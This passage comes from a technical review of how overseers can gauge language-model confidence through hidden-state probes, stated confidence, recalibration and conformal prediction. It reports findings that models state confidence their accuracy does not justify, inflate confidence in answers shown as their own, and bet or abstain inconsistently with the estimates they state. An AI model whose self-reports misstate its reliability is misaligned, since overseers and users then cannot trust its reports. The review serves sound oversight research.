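| Olmo-3-7B | Recalibrated self-report | 0.184 | 0.154 | 0.121 |
| Qwen3-8B | Probe | 0.116 | 0.058 | 0.157 |
| Qwen3-8B | Recalibrated self-report | 0.166 | 0.133 | 0.135 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probe | 0.103 | 0.097 | 0.146 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Recalibrated self-report | 0.081 | 0.055 | 0.090 |

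The probe beat recalibrated stated confidence on all seven datasets for Olmo-3-7B and on five for Qwen3-8B. For gpt-oss-20b, recalibrated stated confidence equalled or beat the probe on all seven. Recalibration alone greatly improved stated confidence. On AIME, Qwen3-8B's raw stated confidence scored 0.409, worse than random guessing, and isotonic regression cut this to 0.133. The probe still took much less compute to run, less than generating one token.

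Other comparisons suggest that when a probe wins, it wins on ranking. Xi and colleagues tested Ministral-3-8B, a model trained to reason before answering, on TriviaQA. Recalibrated stated confidence had an ECE of 0.020 and the probe had 0.023, which is practically a tie. But the Brier score was 0.188 for stated confidence and 0.105 for the probe. With calibration about equal, the gap must come from the probe's better separation of right answers from wrong ones. (Their recalibration also transferred poorly to other question sets, a problem that a later section takes up.)

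Sarfati and colleagues found a similar split on competition mathematics, using a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state accurate confidence. Recalibrated stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe had a higher AUROC (0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, which was based on token probabilities). In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a linear probe narrowly had the best Brier score after recalibration, at 0.184 against 0.187 for the best signal from the model's outputs.

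The case for probes is strongest for models whose stated confidence ranks answers badly. If a model already ranks its answers well, an overseer who wants better calibration can get most of the benefit from a calibrator.

### Are accuracy and stated confidence separate inside the model?

Miao and Ungar offer an explanation for why models' stated confidence can be inaccurate. They trained two linear probes at each layer of open models from three families, with seven or eight billion parameters. One probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly, using hidden states from a prompt that asked only for an answer. The other predicted the confidence the model would state, using hidden states from a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating.

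Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Miao and Ungar plot the cosine between the two probes for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and it stayed below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model represents how likely it is to be correct separately from the confidence it expresses.

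A low cosine is weak evidence for this by itself. Two random directions in a space with 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so the result shows only a lack of alignment. Probes at right angles can even make identical predictions. If two entries of the hidden state always rise and fall together, and one probe puts all its weight on the first while the other puts all its weight on the second, the probes always agree even though their cosine is 0.

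Miao and Ungar partly address this with further checks. When they removed the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence from the hidden states, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power, depending on the layer, so most of the information it used was outside those directions. They also looked for the most strongly correlated combinations of the two sets of directions, and the highest correlation at any layer was 0.40. The two kinds of information seem to be largely separate but weakly related.

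The angle between the directions also depends on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar defined each direction as the difference between the average hidden states of high and low cases, the cosine reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating. It fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt also asked for a solution. They attribute the drop to reasoning that interferes with self-assessment. However, they say they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had started on a solution, so the prompt's wording may be responsible instead.

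Stated confidence still carries some information about accuracy. In the forecasting study, it ranked answers as well as the probe did. The earlier finding also suggests a way to correct stated confidence, which Miao and Ungar tried. They used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question, then pushed the hidden states along the stated-confidence direction until the model's stated number matched the target. On mathematics problems, this cut Mistral-7B's ECE from 0.351 to 0.033. They had recalibrated the probe but not the original stated numbers, so it is unclear how much of the gain a calibrator alone would have given.

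### Reading confidence before the answer

Token probabilities and agreement between samples are available only after the model starts writing. A probe can read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, early enough for the overseer to send the question to a stronger model or look up more evidence. In the forecasting study, probes at that point had an AUROC of about 0.76, the same as the probe that read the finished reasoning.

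One reason may be that the model has often settled on its answer by then. Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster answer without reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, its answer matched the one it most often gave after reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The model may be less likely to settle early on tasks such as mathematics, where it has to work the answer out. Kale found that for mathematics, logic and factual recall, probes at most layers were better calibrated when read after the answer than before it.

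A probe applied before the model answers gives every possible answer the same score, so it can't tell a good answer from a bad one. It can only estimate how hard the question is for the model. Probes applied later also rely heavily on this difficulty. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC on Qwen3-14B was 0.650, well below its overall score. Picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as picking the most common answer.

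The probe can also give fairly high scores to wrong answers that reflect the model's misconceptions. Asked which UK city was the first European City of Culture, in 1990, Qwen3-14B answered York and stated a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow, but the probe gave York a score of 0.665. On multiple-choice questions where the model chose the same wrong answer however the researchers ordered the options, the probe's average score was 0.67. An overseer who accepts every answer scoring above 0.6 would accept many of these errors.

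Reading confidence before the model answers doesn't always work well, either. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 500 TriviaQA questions. In the five larger models, a simple score based on token probabilities detected errors better than the probes did. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.752 for token probabilities, 0.671 for the best probe and 0.630 for the probe read before the answer. Xi and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset with their reasoning models. They had 10,000 training questions, which may explain part of the difference. A reasoning model also often reaches its answer before it writes the answer tokens, which could make those tokens' probabilities less informative.

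### Does the model use what the probe reads?

The main objection to probes is that they show only that information is present in the hidden states. A probe may pick up a by-product, such as the topic of the question, that plays no part in how the model judges its own answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that this can happen in Gemma 3 27B, where probes could predict whether an answer was correct from hidden states at several positions even though altering those states had no effect on the model's stated confidence.

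Roy and colleagues raise a stronger form of the objection. They took the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones and pushed the hidden states along it, at six strengths in each of their seven models. This corrected none of the wrong answers. But they changed only one layer at one position, and a model that hasn't learned a fact may have no right answer to be pushed towards.

The best reply comes from experiments that change the hidden states and observe the effect on the model's output. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that Gemma forms an estimate of its confidence at the line break right after its answer, before it has to report one. When they replaced the hidden state there with one from a low-confidence answer to another question, the stated confidence dropped, although the question and answer stayed the same. The hidden state at the line break explained 38% of the variation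 in stated confidence, while a set of token-probability measures explained 10%.

Internal confidence also affects whether a model answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), Gemma took a multiple-choice test that allowed it to abstain. The researchers computed the average difference between its hidden states in 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence cases. Adding this difference to the hidden states made the model abstain less often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

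These experiments show that the model uses some internal estimate of confidence, but not that it uses the information a correctness probe reads. The model had answered correctly in all 50 cases behind the abstention result, so the direction could not have come from a contrast between right and wrong answers. If Miao and Ungar are right, the estimate the model uses and the information the probe reads may be largely separate.

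A probe that detects a by-product of errors may still help an overseer sort answers, as long as the by-product reliably accompanies the errors. Relying on a by-product matters more when conditions change, because its link to the errors could then break. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) report results that raise this concern in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. On hard mathematics problems, their probe had an AUROC of 0.81, while a classifier that saw only eleven features of the written solution, such as how often the model backtracked, had 0.77 or 0.78. Much of what the probe detected may therefore have been visible in the text.

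### Probes in deployed systems

Google uses probes in public versions of Gemini to detect misuse, not wrong answers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read the model's hidden states as it processes a prompt and estimate whether the user is asking for help with a cyberattack. The best probes performed about as well as a separate language model reading the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

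The researchers also tested a two-step system that acts directly on very low or very high probe scores and lets a language model decide the cases in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. An overseer could use a confidence probe in the same way, reserving resource-intensive checks for answers with middling scores.

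Deployment also showed that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over thousands of tokens can hide a short harmful passage. Kramár and colleagues got better results from probes that use the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) points out that checking every token is fast enough to be practical only if engineers build the probe into the software that runs the model.

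These systems show that a company can afford to run probes on its own models at scale, but they aren't evidence that a probe can reliably detect wrong answers in public use. A request for help with an attack may leave very different traces from a mistaken answer. Customers who rent a model can't use a probe, so Xi and colleagues suggest using one only during training, to teach the model what confidence to state. They had Qwen3-14B answer thousands of questions, replaced each confidence it stated with the probe's score, and trained a base version of the model on the result. On TriviaQA, the ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.178 to 0.024.

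## The case for asking the model how sure it is

Advocates of self-report say its main strength is that anyone who can use a language model can ask it how sure it is. Asking takes only a few extra words of output and no access to the model's weights. It also works on open-ended tasks, where there may be no options to score or short answers to compare across samples. For example, an overseer can ask for the chance that a contract summary leaves out nothing important, or that a planned proof will succeed. The model can also give reasons for its doubts, which may show a reviewer where to look, although the forecasting study found that written reasoning can omit what influenced an estimate. If the reports are poor, developers can train the model to give better ones.

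Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that users rely on the model's stated confidence and on behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. Users will rely on these even if the overseer has a better signal.

There is also some evidence that the model already has an estimate of its confidence before it is asked for one. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B forms its estimate right after answering, and they report similar evidence for a smaller Qwen model and for Magistral Small, a reasoning model. They conclude that stated confidence reflects an evaluation the model makes automatically as it answers.

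### Three ways to ask

The simplest way to ask a model how sure it is is to let it answer and then ask for a number. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the request "Provide the probability that your guess is correct" and tells the model to write nothing else. Other prompts ask for the answer and the confidence together, or for a phrase such as "somewhat high". A program then has to find the number in the reply, and sometimes there isn't one. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) counts a missing number as a separate failure, because a calibration score covers only the replies that the program could read.

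Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study at the AI company Anthropic, described two other methods. One is P(True), which the first section introduced. To allow for other words the model might have written, the score divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of the two possible replies:

P(True) score = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False"))

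If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.60 and "False" 0.15, with the rest going to other words, P(True) is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. P(True) can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas the percentages models state tend to be limited to a few round numbers.

The other method is P(IK), the probability that "I know". The model is trained to predict, before it answers, how likely it is to get the question right. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right, the training data contained that question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", which teaches the model to predict about 0.67. The label measures success, which isn't quite the same as knowledge. For example, a model asked to name a composite number from 1 to 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked at random.

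P(IK) is only loosely a self-report, because the prediction comes from a small extra output, called a value head, attached to the network. The value head is similar to a probe, except that training it also changes the rest of the model. The researchers also tried training the model to state the same prediction in words, in steps of 10%, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and kept the value head.

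### The 2022 Anthropic study

Kadavath and colleagues tested four models, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Nearly all their tests used base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as chat assistants. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities were well calibrated. But the results depended heavily on the format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

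The models then judged their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, school mathematics, programming problems and a task that asks for the missing last word of a passage (LAMBADA). With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, though the examples did less to help it rank right answers above wrong ones. On the short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than at judging their own.

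P(IK) worked well on the kind of question it was trained on. When Kadavath and colleagues trained it on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.624 on school mathematics and 0.606 on LAMBADA. Adding arithmetic, LAMBADA and programming problems to the training data raised the AUROC on school mathematics to 0.752, although school mathematics was still absent from training. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a helpful hint or a document that contained the answer, although the training questions included neither.

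These results encouraged the view that models can assess themselves and get better at it as they get larger. But few users today have the study's set-up of a base model, worked examples in the prompt and visible token probabilities. The one chat-trained version in the study looked badly miscalibrated until the researchers rescaled its probabilities with a temperature of 2.5.

### How overconfident are current models?

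Current models usually state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average. The gap was largest on hard tests, and models were substantially underconfident on easy ones. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found a similar pattern in five models. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy on hard questions, but on easier benchmarks it was often about as well calibrated as token probabilities.

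A model can produce this pattern by giving nearly the same number every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol is an example. In the September 2026 audit mentioned earlier, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, models from six companies answered 41 questions about a collection of financial documents, three times each. GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. On an easier quiz, which asked models to read values from charts, its average stated confidence was 97.9% and it was right 97.1% of the time. Someone who tested it only on charts would have found it almost perfectly calibrated.

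Anthropic's Fable 5 did better on the documents. When it had only the relevant files, its stated confidence averaged about 92 and it was right 89% of the time. Its confidence ratings also helped somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It was right on 95% of the 97 answers it rated 90 or more, but on only 65% of the 20 it rated from 80 to 89. On the chart quiz it was underconfident, with an average stated confidence of 89.3 and 97.1% of its answers right.

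These gaps are approximate because there were few questions and the grading program marked some right answers wrong because of their format. Accepting more formats changed 46 answers from wrong to right across the twelve runs, or about four of the roughly 123 answers in each run. If GPT-5.6-sol had a typical share of these, its gap would still be more than ten points. The share of wrong answers given with high confidence depends more on the grading. When the relevant files were mixed with irrelevant ones, the six models stated a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of their wrong answers, but a provisional regrading cut this to about 50%.

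Overconfidence can also depend on the language of the question. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in English and in African languages. In English, stated confidence was about as well calibrated as token probabilities. In the African languages, stated confidence was worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.561 against 0.429 for token probabilities. An overseer who tested the models only in English would miss this gap.

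### The same answer, asked about differently

A model's stated confidence in an answer depends partly on whose answer it appears to be. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same answers twice, once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, P(True) was 15.8 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. Stated percentages were 18.1 points higher, and confidence expressed in words, which the researchers converted to numbers, was 26.8 points higher. The corresponding increases for GPT-5.2 were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

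In the multiple-choice test, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's answer, so most were answers it would not have chosen. Since only one option is right, the four confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to 198–315% when the options were presented as the model's answers and 135–243% when they were presented as the user's. The effect also appeared on a version of the test without options, with average increases of 7.5 to 19.6 points.

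Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking about it. On MMLU, this lowered ECE by an average of 0.098 to 0.261, depending on the method. The change is free and works through any chat service. Some of the gain probably comes from lowering confidence scores overall, which a post-hoc calibrator could also do.

How the question is asked also matters, at least for small models. Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models about their confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. They decided in advance that if the three measured the same thing, their rank correlations should be at least 0.60. The highest was 0.247, and the correlation between the number and the choice to pass was slightly negative. One reason is that 13,121 of the 15,000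 numbers were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate with the other measures.

Irrelevant text before a question can also raise a model's stated confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested criticism, approval and unrelated remarks. Each raised the models' stated confidence and made it less closely related to the token probabilities. Telling the models to base their stated confidence on their internal probabilities made no significant difference.

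### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Zhang and colleagues tested 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families on eight tasks with fixed options, measuring how closely a model's stated confidence followed the probability it gave to its chosen option. Across questions, the average correlation was 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. When they compared averages for each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation was 0.483. Stated confidence can therefore look reasonable in a summary chart but be little help in choosing which individual answers to check.

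A low correlation doesn't show which signal is wrong, since token probabilities are often miscalibrated. It can also arise because both signals bunch near the top of the scale, as they did in many of the chat-trained models. Even a weak signal can be useful. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1-nano. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, raised this to 78.3%.

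Whether stated confidence or token probability ranks answers better can depend on the prompt used to measure token probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held fixed the answers and stated confidence of five open models on four datasets, then computed the probability of each answer after different prompts. Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. The choice of prompt changed which signal was better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, counting only clear cases. This choice could explain much of the disagreement among earlier studies. On average, stated confidence was worse calibrated than token probabilities measured after either prompt.

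An overseer who has token probabilities can also use them to refine the stated number. Suppose the model writes "90", but gave 90 a probability of 0.6, 80 a probability of 0.3 and 50 a probability of 0.1. The weighted average is 83. Answers with the same round stated number can have slightly different averages, which breaks ties between them. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) tested this kind of weighting. As the least confident answers were discarded step by step, weighting raised the average accuracy of those kept by 2.3 points over the plain stated number, with no extra computation.

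### Does the model act on its stated confidence?

If stated confidence reflects what a model will do, a model that reports doubt should also be readier to abstain, look something up or give way. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by telling models how much an error would cost. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ ranging from 0.1 to 100. With a probability q of being right, answering earns q − (1 − q)λ on average, so a model should answer only when

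q ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10, the threshold is about 0.91. A model that is 90% sure loses 0.1 points on average by answering. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure.

The models hardly responded to the penalties. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, they almost never abstained, even when the penalty was 100. As the penalty rose, their stated confidence stayed about the same, as an honest estimate should, but they also kept answering about as often. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

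Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, withholding any answer whose stated confidence was too low. For penalties of 10 or more on this exam, GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.537 to −0.087. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, the score for never answering. Part of the improvement therefore came from answering less. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero, probably because its average stated confidence was only 0.51 and the rule withheld nearly all its answers.

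Models' bets show a similar gap. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models for the probability of future events, then showed them market odds and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs. In every set-up, each model bet on the side its own estimate favoured at most 79% of the time. A model might reasonably move its estimate part of the way towards the market's after seeing the odds, but that would make its bet smaller, not reverse it. The researchers also offered a search tool for trivia questions. Most models searched somewhat more often when they were less confident, but for one of them, a Mistral model, stated confidence had almost no relation to searching. Better-calibrated models were barely more consistent across the study's tests, though seven models are too few to settle this.

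Other experiments did find a link between stated confidence and behaviour. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues report that stated confidence helped to predict when each of four models would abstain, even after recalibration. It was still a poor guide to errors. Recalibration cut its ECE from 0.16–0.27 to 0.032 or less, but its AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for a signal based on token probabilities. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four non-reasoning models answer, state their confidence and then decide whether to give the answer to a user. Stated confidence predicted that decision substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while calibrated token probabilities predicted correctness better than the decision.

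These findings are compatible with the penalty experiment. Stated confidence may indicate which answers a model is more inclined to give, but the level of doubt at which it abstains barely changes with the penalty for an error. An overseer who wants decisions to reflect that penalty has to set the threshold for abstaining outside the model.

That level can also change between versions of a model. Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos 5.1 that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions when it has no access to sources. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. An overseer who had treated Mythos 5's willingness to answer as a sign of reliability would need to retest that assumption on the new version.

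### Training better self-reports

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately if they have good targets. Xi and colleagues, as the previous section described, used a probe's scores as targets and greatly improved Qwen3-14B's calibration. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) lists other attempts, including ConfTuner, which trains with a penalty similar to the Brier score, and ADVICE, which trains the model to base its confidence on the answer it gave.

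Cacioli's own experiment shows how much the choice of training examples matters. Before training, Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions, and its stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.554. A probe on its hidden states reached 0.837, so the stated confidence had room to improve. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and converted the number of correct answers into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Counting the correct answers required an answer key. Cacioli then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, paired with the target.

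Cacioli's preregistered plan used only questions where the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. The plan failed, with AUROC falling to 0.509 and accuracy falling from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the preregistered rules required stopping. The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets, so the model had almost no examples of when to state low confidence.

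Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from the targets rather than from practice with the format. The trained model rated almost every answer at either 95% or 5%. It was right on 77.1% of the answers it rated at 95% and on 22.3% of those it rated at 5%. An overseer with time to check one answer in five could only pick at random from the answers rated at 5%, which would catch about 31% of the errors, compared with 20% from random checks of all the answers.

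The second model also lost accuracy, answering 49.7% of the questions correctly. The first had lost about as much after training only on right answers, so the false answers in the second training set are probably not the whole cause. Cacioli, who made the change after seeing the first attempt fail and reused the same test questions, describes the result as exploratory.

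## The case for combining them, and how each copes with new kinds of question

The approaches described so far can be combined, because conformal prediction accepts any number as its nonconformity score. An overseer can give it a score read from the model's hidden states, or the model's stated confidence. Supporters of combining them point out that the external layer supplies the guarantee, which holds however poor the score is, and that a better internal score makes the prediction sets smaller. The abstention method that Xu and colleagues tested already works this way.

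This argument follows directly from the proof of coverage for familiar kinds of question, but it is disputed for new kinds. If an overseer calibrates the layer on law questions and users then ask about chemistry, the calibration and test cases are not exchangeable, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds. The case for combining them then depends on whether internal signals still separate right answers from wrong ones after signals from the model's outputs have stopped doing so.

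### A conformal score built from every layer

Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, measured how much a question helps a model to predict its own answer, and they made this half of a conformal score. They had the model sample between 10 and 50 answers to each question. For every sampled answer, they took the hidden states at each layer of the network and converted them into token probabilities, using the step that the model normally applies only after the final layer. They did this with the question in the prompt and again without it. The gain at a layer is

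gain = H(answer without the question) − H(answer with the question)

where H is the average of −log p over the answer's tokens, and p is the probability the layer gives to each token.

Suppose the answer is the single letter B. If one layer gives B a probability of 0.5 with the question and 0.05 without it, the gain is log(0.5/0.05), or 2.30. If another layer gives B a probability of 0.02 with the question and 0.04 without it, the gain is −0.69. Wang, Kuang and colleagues add up the gains from all the layers, because useful information can appear midway through the network and fade before the output.

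Three more steps turn these totals into a nonconformity score:

1. Rescale the totals for each question so that the lowest sample gets 0 and the highest gets 1.
2. For each distinct answer, average the rescaled totals of the samples that gave it. Then take the midpoint between this average and the share of samples that gave the answer.
3. Subtract the result from 1.

Suppose 12 of 20 sampled answers are B, 6 are C and 2 are D, with rescaled totals of 1, 0.7 and 0. The midpoints are 0.8 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.05 for D, so the nonconformity scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.6, the prediction set contains B and C. The rest of the method is ordinary split conformal prediction.

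The main test used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in which most questions have ten options. The researchers calibrated on one subject and tested on another, using five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared their score with SConU-Pro, a conformal method that relies on the model's outputs. Averaged over the models, the share of sets without the right answer was 11.9% with their score and 14.4% with SConU-Pro, and the average set had 1.80 options instead of 2.17. Both figures improved for all five models. The benefit was smaller when calibration and test questions came from the same medical exam, where the average set for Qwen2.5-7B shrank only from 1.70 to 1.63 options.

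This fits the claim that internal signals help most when the subject changes, but it is hard to tell how much they contributed. Half the score is agreement between samples, an output signal, and the researchers report no test of the internal half alone. They also don't state a target error rate for the cross-subject averages. Both methods would have missed a 10% target but comfortably met a 20% one. Averaging over many pairs of subjects can also hide very poor coverage on some pairs.

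The rescaling step has a drawback too. Some sample always gets 1 and another gets 0, so the internal half can't show that the model is unsure about a question as a whole. Taken literally, the formula also penalizes unanimity on multiple-choice questions. If all the samples are the same letter, the highest and lowest totals are equal and the internal half is 0, so the answer's nonconformity score is 0.5. If 19 of 20 samples agree and their answer has the higher total, its score is only 0.025.

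Wang, Kuang and colleagues claim that a score that ranks answers better will give smaller sets at a similar error rate. They don't claim that internal scores restore the guarantee when the subject changes. Whether the combination helps with new kinds of question therefore depends on how well internal signals still rank answers to those questions.

### How probes rank unfamiliar answers

Earlier studies disagreed about how well probes cope with new kinds of question, partly because they tested different probes and changed the data in different ways. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes and evaluated them with a common set of tests called ProbeDrift. Each probe learned from 1,800 graded answers. In the easiest test, these came from the same dataset as the test questions. In the others, they came from a mix of nine other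 datasets, from one other dataset for the same task, or from datasets for a different task. In the last case, a probe might learn from summaries of news articles and then score answers to trivia questions.

The measure was the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), where 1 matches the ideal ordering and 0 is chance. The comparison signal was sequence probability, the probability the model gave to its whole answer. It needs no graded answers, so its score doesn't depend on the training data. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three datasets with short answers (about two words) and three with long ones (about 38 words).

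| Probe's training data | Middle-layer probe, short answers | Final-layer probe, short answers | Sequence probability, short answers | Middle-layer probe, long answers | Sequence probability, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
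| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the middle-layer probe beat sequence probability only when it was trained on the same dataset it was tested on, and on Gemma-2-9B it scored lower even then (0.58 against 0.64). Stacey and colleagues also tried more elaborate probes, including some that use the model's attention patterns, and methods that combine a probe with sequence probability. On unfamiliar short-answer data, only one of these existing methods beat sequence probability, and only in one setting (0.59 against 0.57).

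Task type was an unreliable guide to how well a probe would transfer. For the short-answer tests, the only "same task" training dataset was MedQUAD, a set of medical questions and answers. On both models, the middle-layer probe did worse when trained on MedQUAD than on three sets of summaries, although some other probes did better. An overseer can't assume that a probe will transfer just because the old and new data are both question answering.

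These figures depend on how the researchers graded the answers. They mostly used AlignScore, a program that rates how well an answer agrees with a reference. When GPT-5 graded the test answers instead, the middle-layer probe scored 0.68 on familiar short-answer data and 0.31 to 0.55 on unfamiliar data, a smaller drop in most settings than with AlignScore.

Grading mattered even more for long answers. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, a probe trained and tested on GPT-5's grades scored 0.69 on familiar data and 0.31 to 0.46 on unfamiliar data. The near-zero results in the table are therefore partly due to the grades. But when the researchers trained the probe on GPT-5's grades and tested it on AlignScore's, its PRR was −0.08 even on familiar data. The two sets of grades evidently measure different things, so an overseer has to decide what counts as a good long answer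 before training a probe to recognize one.

### Why the probes fail, and what helps

Stacey and colleagues found evidence that a model's hidden states still contain information about correctness when a probe fails on new questions. Simple linear probes worked when trained and tested on each dataset separately, but the combination of hidden-state entries that predicted correctness differed between datasets. In the notation used earlier, the weights w that suit summaries point in the wrong direction for trivia.

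They illustrated the change by reducing the hidden states to the two dimensions that best predicted the grades in the training data. Right and wrong answers formed partly separate groups when the training data came from the same dataset, but the groups largely overlapped when it came from another task. The rank correlation between the prediction and the grade fell from 0.52 to 0.25 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and from 0.35 to −0.09 on PubMedQA.

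Some of the model's answers on PubMedQA were a bare yes or no, and AlignScore gave these low grades. A probe trained there could also learn a by-product, distrust of very short answers, which would be no use on trivia questions, where right answers are usually short. Stacey and colleagues found that separating the bare answers from the longer ones did not by itself give good performance on PubMedQA, so answer length can be only part of the explanation.

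Some design choices helped probes cope with unfamiliar data but made little difference on familiar data. Averaged over Llama, Gemma and three datasets, a middle-layer probe had a PRR of 0.58 on familiar data and a final-layer probe had 0.52. When the training data came from a different task, the figures were 0.25 and −0.05. Averaging the hidden states over all the tokens in the answer, instead of using only the last token, raised the PRR on data from a different task from 0.09 to 0.25, but barely changed it on familiar data. An overseer who tests probes only on familiar questions could easily choose the worse version.

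Bigger probes and more training data of the same kind did little to improve transfer to different tasks. Most of the alternative designs transferred about equally well, and quadrupling the training data for Llama raised the different-task PRR only from 0.30 to 0.32. Even the 0.30 was lucky, since the average over five training runs with different random seeds was 0.22.

A probe's input can matter more than its size. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of input to a linear probe, using seven datasets in three formats (short answer, yes-or-no and multiple choice). For Qwen3-8B, a probe given the average hidden state had an AUROC of 0.80 on a new dataset in the same format and 0.64 on a new format. The AUROC fell further, from 0.82 to 0.55, for a probe given the split of the model's attention between the prompt and its own earlier words.

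The most stable input was a set of three numbers. Two describe how much the hidden states vary from layer to layer, and the third is the entropy of the token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. A probe using these had an AUROC of 0.76 on the question format it was trained on and 0.75 on a new one. Having so few inputs leaves it little room to learn details specific to one dataset. But compact inputs aren't always stable. When Srey and colleagues used a single measure of variation between layers, probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders. The best inputs were also different for Gemma 3 12B.

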